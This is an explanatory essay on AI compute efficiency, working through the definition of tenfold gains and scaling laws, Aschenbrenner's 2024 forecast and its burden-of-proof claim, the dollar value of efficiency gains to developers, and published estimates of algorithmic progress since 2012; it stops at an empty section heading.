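# Can tenfold gains in AI compute efficiency continue, and who must prove that progress will stop?

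## What is a tenfold gain in compute efficiency, and what was claimed about its future?

Compute efficiency, in artificial intelligence, is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. A developer who wants a stronger model can buy more chips and run them for longer, or find a better training method, so that the same chips yield a stronger model or a tenth as many yield an equally strong one. Methods have improved a great deal since about 2012, and forecasts of AI depend heavily on whether they will keep improving. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that they would, and that anyone who expects a sudden stop carries the burden of proof. Judging his argument requires defining "ten times", which has one precise meaning here and several loose ones.

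### Training compute and scaling laws

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts its training text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, each parameter requires about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

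By that rule, training a model with 200 billion parameters on a little over 8 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about that much. Outside estimates range from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵. The largest training runs have very likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People in the field measure compute in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

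Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and scored each by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. For models of the best size for their compute budget, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. This one held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, though Kaplan and colleagues expected loss to level off before reaching zero. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that because the curve is so regular, developers can estimate what a bigger run will achieve before they pay for it.

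Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

### What a tenfold gain is

Suppose an old training method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of capability, and a new method needs 10²⁴. The new method's efficiency gain, also called its compute multiplier, is the ratio of the two, which is ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure when it calls one algorithm two times better than another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

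A developer can use the gain to train an equally good model with less compute, or keep using 10²⁵ FLOP and get a better model. Effective compute describes the second choice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines it as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. In the example, using 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method amounts to 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, because the old method would need 10²⁶ FLOP to produce an equally good model. The figure depends on which old method is chosen for comparison.

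Developers rarely find the ratio by training two full-sized models and comparing them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cheaper procedure. The developers train a baseline at several small sizes and fit a scaling law to it, of the form L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Then they train with the proposed change, note the loss it reaches, and solve the baseline formula for the compute the old method would have needed to reach that loss. Dividing by the compute they actually spent gives the gain:

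gain = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b) ÷ C

They run these tests on models of about 300 million to 6 billion parameters before training a target model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token. A change passes only if its gain holds reliably across model sizes and it does not harm training stability or results on other tests.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss makes a large difference to a gain measured this way. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a method that lowers the loss by 1% at equal compute counts as a gain of about 1.2 times, and one that lowers it by 11% counts as a tenfold gain. "Ten times more efficient" therefore means that the old method would need ten times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the new model may be far less than ten times better at its job.

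The gain can also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method matches the old one's result at compute C while using only C/f(C). If f is constant, one number describes the improvement at every scale. If f rises with C, the same improvement might give a small gain in a small experiment and a large one in a full-sized run, so a claim of a tenfold gain needs to specify the amount of compute it applies to. The example above assumes that f is constant between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

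Researchers usually call the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability "algorithmic progress", but better training data also reduces the compute needed, and Epoch AI counts gains from both algorithms and data.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, by his own account for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that he then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he launched alongside a 165-page essay. He therefore had a commercial as well as an intellectual interest in the forecast. That interest doesn't invalidate his reasoning, which he lays out with more numbers than most forecasters offer.

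*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets out to "count the OOMs", or orders of magnitude, in AI progress. It splits recent progress into three parts: more physical compute, better efficiency, and "unhobbling", meaning changes that release abilities a trained model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools. Physical compute had been growing at about 0.5 OOM a year. Aschenbrenner estimated that efficiency was also growing at about 0.5 OOM a year, based on a study of image recognition from 2012 to 2021 and Ho and colleagues' study of language models from 2012 to 2023. His efficiency figure excludes unhobbling and covers only improvements that yield a better base model, the product of the first and broadest stage of training.

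He had less evidence for the years just before he wrote because the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency figures, so he relied partly on prices. At release, GPT-4 cost customers about as much as GPT-3 had, though it was far more capable, and a later Google model gave roughly similar results for less than a fiftieth of GPT-4's original price. He acknowledged that these are costs of running a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one. From all this evidence, he inferred that efficiency had contributed 1 to 2 OOM between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He advised readers to "Trust the trendline" because the long-run trend looked straight to him, even though individual discoveries seemed random.

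Four years at 0.5 OOM a year is 2 OOM, so he forecast that the compute needed for a GPT-4-level model would fall about a hundredfold by the end of 2027, with a range of 1 to 3 OOM. He then added 2 to 3 OOM of physical compute, for a best guess of about 5 OOM of effective compute. That is a factor of 100,000, another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The forecast ranges from one to three orders of magnitude (OOM) over four years. Efficiency would have to multiply by 5.6 every year to gain 3 OOM, but by only 1.8 to gain 1 OOM. The forecast would therefore still hold if progress slowed to half its past rate.

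Three footnotes to this passage (19 to 21 in the PDF edition) contain much of the argument. In one, attached to the claim that the trend should continue, Aschenbrenner writes that after more than a decade of consistent improvement, the burden of proof would fall on those who suggest that "it will all suddenly come to a halt". In another, he puts the economic return on a threefold gain at tens of billions of dollars or more, given what the largest computing clusters cost. In the remaining one, he estimates that a rare large breakthrough like the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based, is worth a gain of "very roughly" ten times.

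He wrote that efficiencies "will become harder to find as we pick the low-hanging fruit", but that AI companies were rapidly increasing the money and talent they devoted to finding them. In what he called "napkin math", he estimated that a hundredfold improvement had taken four years, during which the research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold, so the effort needed had grown more slowly than the results.

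Elsewhere he conceded that companies were running short of internet text to train on, and that if nobody found a way around the shortage there was "a very real chance things stall out". He also expected efficiency gains to slow after the early 2030s, since money and talent cannot keep multiplying once most available scientists already work on AI. And he accepted that efficiency has a ceiling. A further 25 OOM is impossible because it would mean training a GPT-4-level model with a handful of arithmetic operations, though he thought another 5 OOM quite plausible. His claim therefore covers a few years and does not address whether efficiency can go on rising indefinitely.

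### Three meanings of "ten times"

People who discuss whether "tenfold gains" can continue may have quite different things in mind.

A tenfold gain can come from a single large breakthrough, like the Transformer in Aschenbrenner's footnote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers: frequently small ones of about 1.2 times, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while a very large one of about 10. If their effects multiply cleanly, thirteen gains of 1.2 times come to slightly more than a single gain of ten.

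A tenfold gain can also be the combined effect of all the improvements found over about two years, at 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Aschenbrenner's trend produces tenfold gains in this sense, which doesn't require any single tenfold discovery.

A tenfold gain can also mean a rate of ten times every year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives this as a best guess for recent progress, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year, and its writer makes clear that the number is rough. The guess includes the later stages of training, which Aschenbrenner mostly counts as "unhobbling", so his figure and Epoch's do not measure quite the same thing.

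Over one year the three readings look like neighbours. Over four years they have little to do with each other:

| Meaning of "ten times" | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | FLOP then needed for a result that once took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough in the first year, nothing else | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10²⁴ |
| Ten times every two years (0.5 OOM a year) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 10²³ |
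| Ten times every year (1 OOM a year) | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 10²¹ |

Older models help put the last column in perspective. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ in 2019. At Aschenbrenner's rate, someone in 2027 could train a GPT-4-level model with a third of GPT-3's compute. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, a quarter of GPT-2's compute would be enough. Epoch AI's writer ran a similar check on his own guess. It implied that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came out almost six years after GPT-2, was a million times more efficient, which seemed crazy to him because the two designs are not very different. He kept the guess and looked for the explanation in better data and in methods whose gains grow with scale.

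### The argument as numbered premises

Aschenbrenner makes his case in a few sentences and some footnotes, and it leaves several steps unstated. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Improvements of very different kinds can go on one scale, as multipliers of training compute.
2. On that scale, efficiency has risen by about 0.5 OOM a year for more than a decade.
3. The rise came from a continuing flow of discoveries, so that the luck involved in each one averages out over the years.
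4. Even a threefold gain is worth tens of billions of dollars to a developer, so developers will keep paying for the search.
5. Gains get harder to find, but research effort is growing fast enough to make up for it, and no fundamental limit is close.
6. After so long a record, a forecaster should expect the trend to continue, and anyone who predicts a sudden halt has to supply the evidence.
7. Therefore efficiency will rise by about 2 OOM, and by at least 1 and at most 3, between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.

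Premise 4 gives developers a motive to look for further gains, but premise 5 is needed to show that there are any left to find. Premise 3 matters because a decade of gains from hundreds of separate discoveries is a much larger statistical sample than a decade of gains from two or three.

The argument is weakest in the step from premise 6 to premise 7. Gains could continue at the old rate, slow down, or stop. Aschenbrenner assigns the burden of proof to people who predict a stop, but a sharp enough slowdown would also make his forecast wrong. Someone who expected only 0.2 OOM a year after GPT-4 would predict a roughly sixfold gain by the end of 2027, which is below his range even though gains would not have stopped.

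## How much is a threefold or tenfold gain worth?

Aschenbrenner did not show how he valued a threefold gain at tens of billions of dollars. There are two reasonable ways to calculate the figure, and one gives an answer three times as large as the other.

### Two ways to price a gain

Let B be a training budget and m the efficiency gain. A developer that is content with the capability it already gets for B can now get it for B/m. It saves

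B − B/m = B(1 − 1/m).

A developer that goes on spending B gets a better model instead. To train an equally good one with the old method, it would have needed m times as much computing, at a cost of mB. The extra hardware bill it avoids, or the replacement cost of the gain, is

mB − B = (m − 1)B.

With a budget of $10 billion, the two formulas give these values:

| Efficiency gain | Saving, B(1 − 1/m) | Replacement cost, (m − 1)B |
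|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | $1.7 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 times | $6.7 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 times | $9 billion | $90 billion |

A threefold gain on a $10 billion budget is therefore worth "tens of billions" only in terms of replacement cost. The money saved can never exceed the budget, however large the gain. A threefold gain would save $20 billion only if the developer were already spending $30 billion.

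The gain is normally worth an amount between the two figures to the developer. It is worth at least the saving, because the developer can always train the same model as before and keep the money it saves. It is usually worth less than the replacement cost. A developer that spent $10 billion on the old method could have spent $30 billion to get the better model but chose not to, so the better model can't have been worth an extra $20 billion to it.

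A middle case is a developer that spends a fixed budget B of $10 billion, regardless of the price of compute. When the effective price of a unit of compute is p, the developer buys B/p units, so a small fall in price is worth B/p times the size of the fall. An m-fold gain in efficiency lowers the price from 1 to 1/m, and adding up the value of each small fall gives B × ln(m). That is $11 billion for a threefold gain and $23 billion for a tenfold one. If spending is fixed in this way, Aschenbrenner's figure only just holds at this budget.

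The upper limit does not hold when a developer cannot get the hardware it wants. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* says a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A method that triples effective compute this month could be worth more than the hardware it replaces, because the hardware would arrive after developers had finished competing on that generation of models.

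### What the largest developers spend

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to accounts it published that autumn as part of its plan to go public (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*).

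The accounts show why companies pursue even small efficiency gains. If a routine gain of 1.2 times applied to every use of compute at Anthropic, it would cut the company's quarterly compute bill by about $1.65 billion. That is nearly as much as its personnel costs for the same quarter, which Dina gives as $1.7 billion, including pay in shares.

Aschenbrenner's footnote referred to the cost of clusters. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The largest sites are roughly that size. A developer that owned one and wanted three times the effective compute through hardware alone would need two more, for $76 billion. To match a tenfold gain, it would need nine more, for $342 billion.

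Those sums overstate the value of a gain, because a data centre is used for years and for many jobs. Spread over five years, the $38 billion comes to $7.6 billion a year, or $8.5 billion with running costs. A training run that occupied the whole site for three months would cost about $2.1 billion. So the $10 billion budget in the worked example is realistic for a year's use of a very large data centre, or for all of Anthropic's computing in a quarter, but it is probably too high for a single training run today.

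### Which part of the bill a gain reduces

Companies use compute to train the models they release, run experiments, and serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which is based on press reports, gives a fairly similar split for 2025, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

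Research and development includes the final training runs and the experiments that lead up to them. Anthropic has not published how it splits compute between the two, but Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs.

How much of this a better training method would save depends on what it improves. It certainly cuts the cost of the final run. It also cuts the cost of the large share of experiments that are themselves training runs, but if its gain grows with scale, it will cut the cost of small experiments by a smaller factor than that of large ones.

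A more efficient training method makes customers' requests cheaper to serve only if it yields a smaller model of equal quality. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and developers usually increase the two together. If a threefold gain lets them shrink both by the same factor, the model will have about 42% fewer parameters, since that factor is √3, or about 1.7. Each answer then costs about 42% less to produce, while training costs 67% less.

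The table applies this to a bill of $40 billion a year, assuming that two-thirds goes to research and development. The two cases have final runs using half or a fifth of the research compute. Half is generous, given the estimate for OpenAI, and a fifth is a lower assumption for comparison.

| Spending that benefits | Amount a year | Saved by a threefold gain | Saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
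| Final runs only, at a fifth of research compute | $5 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Final runs only, at half of research compute | $13 billion | $8.9 billion | $12 billion |
| All research and development | $27 billion | $18 billion | $24 billion |
| Research and development, plus serving through smaller models | $40 billion | $23 billion | $33 billion |

If only final runs benefit, a threefold gain saves one company $4 billion to $9 billion a year. The gain's replacement cost is three times the saving, or $11 billion to $27 billion. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore about right for 2026 on most ways of counting. It fails on the narrowest, which counts only the money saved on final runs.

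Much of this money would be hard to save quickly. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it cannot change most of its near-term costs. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare the company to an airline that has leased its aircraft and must pay for them whether or not the seats are full. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic could give up soonest. After a sudden gain in efficiency, Anthropic would still have to pay for the rest, but it could rent out those chips or use them to train a better model.

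### Why the developer keeps only part of the value

Rivals eventually match efficiency gains. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Suppose a threefold gain saves its inventor $23 billion a year, and every competitor matches it after four months. Competition would then push prices down towards the new cost. If customers received the whole benefit from that point, the inventor would have kept four months of savings, or about $8 billion.

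This figure is rough because the four months measure how long rivals take to match a capability, and they may do so without learning the method, either by training on the leader's outputs or by making a different discovery. A company that keeps its method secret could go on training more cheaply than its competitors for much longer than four months. Still, a company that expects to lose most of a discovery's benefit has a reason to spend less on research and copy others, even when the discovery would be worth far more to the industry as a whole.

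Measured by savings, each successive gain is worth less. A threefold gain on a $10 billion run saves $6.7 billion and leaves a bill of $3.3 billion. A second threefold gain saves two-thirds of the remaining bill, or $2.2 billion, and a third saves $0.7 billion. Measured by replacement cost, each gain is worth more than the last, because it multiplies the effect of the earlier ones. The first is worth $20 billion and the second $60 billion. The incentive to look for more gains therefore grows for a developer that wants ever better models, but soon becomes very small for one that only wants to reproduce last year's model.

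Both calculations assume that the gains multiply. Two methods that each give a threefold gain when tested alone may remove some of the same waste, for instance by filtering out much of the same useless text. If together they give a fivefold gain rather than a ninefold one, the second saves $1.3 billion instead of $2.2 billion. A company that adds up the separately measured values of its discoveries will overestimate their combined value.

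Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so each further step in capability costs much more than the last. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) uses a scaling law in which the part of the loss above its floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.063. On that curve, a developer needs 5.3 times as much compute to cut that part by 10%. If a model cost $10 billion, a model one 10% step better would cost $53 billion, and a model two steps better would cost $284 billion. A tenfold efficiency gain would lower the cost of the two-step model to $28 billion, still nearly three times the original budget.

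Whether such a step is worth its price depends on what customers will pay for it, and loss is a poor guide to that. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion (Josh You and Lynette Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). You and Bye attribute the growth of recent years partly to better models and partly to more people adopting existing ones, so we can't calculate from it what one step is worth. But it does show that models can become much more valuable to customers while loss is falling slowly.

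### The argument that scaling needs repeated doublings

Lu draws a general conclusion from the rising cost of each step, which is that progress by scaling can't continue for long without repeated gains in efficiency. The argument begins by separating two things that people usually call compute. "Logical compute" is the number of operations that a plain reference version of the model would need, with every parameter in use and every number stored at the same precision. The physical burden is the electricity, time and hardware that a developer actually uses to get the same result. They are related by

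power × time = logical compute ÷ efficiency.

Efficiency in this equation comes from better chips, shorter number formats, designs that use only part of the model for each token, and software that keeps the chips busy. Scaling laws relate loss to logical compute, which, according to Lu, is why the same kind of law has held through so many changes in hardware and design. Engineers have mostly reduced the resources needed to move along the curve without changing the curve.

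Lu then adds time. Suppose a developer has the same power and hardware budget every year, and efficiency doubles β times a year. If C₀ is the logical compute that one year's resources provide at the start, the total after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × [1 + (2^(βt) − 1) ÷ (β ln 2)].

If efficiency never improves, compute accumulates at a steady rate. After ten years the total is 11 times C₀, and the loss above the floor is 14% lower. If efficiency doubles every two years, the total is about 90 times C₀ and the loss above the floor is 25% lower. If it doubles every 16 months, an earlier estimate for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, the total is about 350 times C₀ and the loss above the floor is 31% lower.

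The formula doesn't show that doublings are "required", because it holds the yearly budget constant, and budgets have been growing very fast. A developer with no efficiency gains could match the doubling-every-two-years case with a yearly budget about nine times as large, and Anthropic's compute spending grew by more than that in two years.

But more spending can make up for slower efficiency gains only for a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The leading developers have recently increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they use most of those chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require worldwide investment to more than double every year. Lu's argument becomes much stronger at that point,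 because most further growth would have to come from efficiency.

Lu's definition of efficiency is also broader than the gains at issue in Aschenbrenner's forecast, because it includes better chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That is 0.58 doublings a year, slightly more than the 0.5 that Lu uses as a baseline. The comparison is loose because Lu measures efficiency per unit of energy, not per dollar, but it suggests that chipmakers could meet a modest version of the requirement even if nobody found a better training method.

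The argument is mainly about what the industry needs. Lu compares it to Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, which helped the chip industry plan its work. As Lu acknowledges, that expectation was useful because the physics of semiconductors made repeated doublings plausible for a long time. Engineers organised their search for improvements around the industry's needs, but whether they found any depended on the physics.

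### Why cheaper training can raise the total bill

If training becomes three times cheaper, companies may well spend more on it rather than less. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal by making steam power worth using in more places.

The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If developers buy m^e times as much effective compute when its effective price falls by a factor of m, their total spending changes by a factor of m^(e − 1). For a threefold gain, spending falls by 42% if e = 0.5, stays the same if e = 1 (the middle case above), and rises by 73% if e = 1.5.

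There are good reasons to think e has recently been above 1. Cheaper capability makes it worthwhile to build models that nobody would have paid for at the old price, and those models attract customers whose tasks the earlier ones could not do. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Competition also pushes companies to spend, since a company that keeps its savings while its rivals train larger models may lose customers. Axios reported in April 2026 that the cost of computing was plummeting but usage was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising.

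These figures don't isolate the effect of efficiency, however. Spending would have risen anyway as investors offered more money and customers discovered what the models could do, and no one has observed the same industry without the efficiency gains. The rebound could also reverse if customers stopped paying more for better models, because developers would then have no use for the extra capability and would cut spending with each gain.

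For now, an efficiency gain is unlikely to reduce a company's compute bill. The developer will probably spend the same amount or more and have a better model to sell. Replacement cost, the price of enough extra hardware to match the gain, therefore reflects what developers want better than the saving does. It is still an upper limit on the gain's value to any company that could have bought that hardware and chose not to.

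### From a large reward to a supply of discoveries

The fourth premise of Aschenbrenner's argument, that even a threefold gain is valuable enough to keep developers searching, therefore holds up well. But companies would go on searching even if few gains were left. A company will pay for a search if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the discovery exceeds the cost. If a threefold gain is worth $20 billion and the search costs $1 billion, the chance of success need only exceed 5%. For a tenfold gain worth $90 billion, a chance of just over 1% is enough at the same cost. One would therefore expect heavy spending on research whether gains were plentiful or had become rare.

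The reward also depends on compute budgets. Both formulas are proportional to B, so if budgets fell by half, every gain would be worth half as much. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic has committed to spending more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030, and has told investors that much of its revenue does not come from long-term contracts. If that revenue fell short, the company would have less to spend on research, and each discovery would be worth less to it. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, the search for gains would probably continue even if budgets fell considerably, though with a weaker incentive.

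A very large reward can be evidence against easy gains. Several companies have had billions of dollars at stake for years, and each employs many people who would recognise a tenfold improvement. If money and attention were enough to find an improvement like that, one of these companies would probably be using it already. The remaining gains are more likely to be hard to find, or to have been impossible to find until something else changed, such as the size of the computers or the methods already in use.

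## How fast has efficiency improved since 2012?

Aschenbrenner's forecast is based on the claim that efficiency has grown about 3.2-fold, or half an order of magnitude (OOM), every year for more than a decade. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold, partly because researchers measured different things and partly because they had very few suitable models to measure.

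### Two ways to measure the rate

One way to measure efficiency gains is to fix a level of capability and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. The rate of progress is how fast that minimum falls each year. This method doesn't require a theory of how capability depends on compute. But only a few models set a new low at a given level, so the trend line may rest on three or four points.

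The other method uses every model with a known size and score, including those that set no record. The researcher takes a scaling law, adds a term for the passage of time, and fits the result to the data. In slightly simplified notation, the equation that Ho and colleagues used in 2024 is

L = E + A × N^(−α) × e^(−gt) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−ht)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and t is the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication. The fit supplies the other values:

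- E is the loss floor, which the preferred version leaves out because the data could not pin it down.
- A and B set the size of two errors, one from having too small a model and one from having too little text.
- α and β determine how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.
- g and h determine how quickly the errors shrink each year if N and D stay the same. All the algorithmic progress in the equation is in these two numbers.

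A year of progress reduces the first error as much as multiplying N by e^(g/α) would, and the second as much as multiplying D by e^(h/β) would. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a year of progress multiplies effective compute by e^(g/α + h/β). With the fitted values g = 0.004, α = 0.068, h = 0.036 and β = 0.040, the exponent is 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.7 months.

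The rate is a ratio with a very small number, β, in the denominator, so a modest error in β changes the answer a great deal. Because g and h do not vary with t, the equation gives a constant rate even if the real rate changed over time.

### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared later neural networks with AlexNet, the 2012 network whose success at labelling photographs set off the current wave of interest in AI. They retrained later designs from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, where an answer was correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by a factor of 1.7 a year.

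Hernandez and Brown gave no confidence interval for their 44-fold estimate, and small decisions affected it. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy about two-thirds of the way through its training. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Adjusting how quickly the later designs learned at each stage of training often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Progress was much faster on some other tasks, such as machine translation, where they found a 61-fold gain in three years.

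In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted an equation with a time term to published results for more than a hundred image classifiers. They estimated that compute requirements halved every 8.95 months (95% interval 3.55 to 25.40 months), which is a yearly gain of 2.5 times (1.4 to 10). This is the image-recognition study that Aschenbrenner relied on.

They also showed that the fixed-level method finds much faster progress when the chosen level is harder. In their estimates, the compute needed to label 60% of images correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 84% accuracy it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88%, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 20 days. This happens because an old design may need a huge amount of compute to reach a modern score, if it can reach it at all.

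### Language models up to 2023

For language models, Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 models on three standard collections of test text, two of them from Wikipedia. They tried about 90 versions of their equation and chose one that predicted results left out of the fit well. Its median estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means efficiency improves 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3).

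Over four years, that interval is 1.0 to 3.2 OOM, almost exactly the range Aschenbrenner gave for the period up to the end of 2027. But it was calculated on the assumption that the chosen equation is correct. When the researchers pooled their ten best versions of the equation, the median halving time hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold gain each year. Epoch AI now gives the study's interval, recalculated with updated data, as 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the central estimate still roughly 3.

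As a check, Ho and colleagues also applied the fixed-level method to their data. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with every 6.9 months for Gopher, a larger model from 2021, and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, a model from 2019. The two methods roughly agree, though the choice of reference model changes the halving time by a factor of 2.5.

The central rate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for such a comparison, so the total is an extrapolation from many smaller differences.

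### Estimates from newer models

Loss on Wikipedia text says little about what a recent model can do for its users, so newer estimates use benchmark scores instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then wrote capability as

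C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, whose developers had used the same method and data for all of them. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, as much compute every year.

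The estimate of k came from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Taken separately, they imply 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold efficiency gains a year, and their 95% intervals range from 1 (no gain) to 50.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it can complete on half its attempts. Within two model families, 1% more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. Horizons have doubled about every seven months, and based on that relationship, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce the trend alone. It grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a gain of about 3.5-fold a year for better methods, with a 95% interval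 of about 2 to 37.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives by far the highest figures. Scher returned to the fixed-level method, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average weighted by his judgement of the data. Overall, he expected a 20-fold gain in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

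Anson Ho, the first author of two of these studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He guessed that efficiency improves tenfold a year, based on personal judgement rather than a new model.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval | OOM over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019, fixed level | 1.7 times | None given | 0.9 |
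| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, fitted equation | 2.5 times | 1.4–10 (95%) | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language, 2012–2023, fitted equation | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 (95%), later 1.5–64 | 1.7 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5 times | 2–37 (95%) | 2.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, most capable models | 6 times | 1–50 (across three families) | 3.1 |
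| Epoch AI's newsletter, 2026 | Judgement, all training | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) | 4.0 |
| Scher | Many benchmarks, 2023–2025, fixed levels | 16–60 times | 2–200 (80%, around his guess of 20) | 4.8–7.0 |

The newer estimates are mostly higher, but that is weak evidence that progress has accelerated. They cover different years, measure capability differently, and include some of the gains from post-training (the later stages of training that shape behaviour and reasoning). Any of these differences could have raised the estimates even if the rate of progress stayed the same.

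### Why the estimates differ so much

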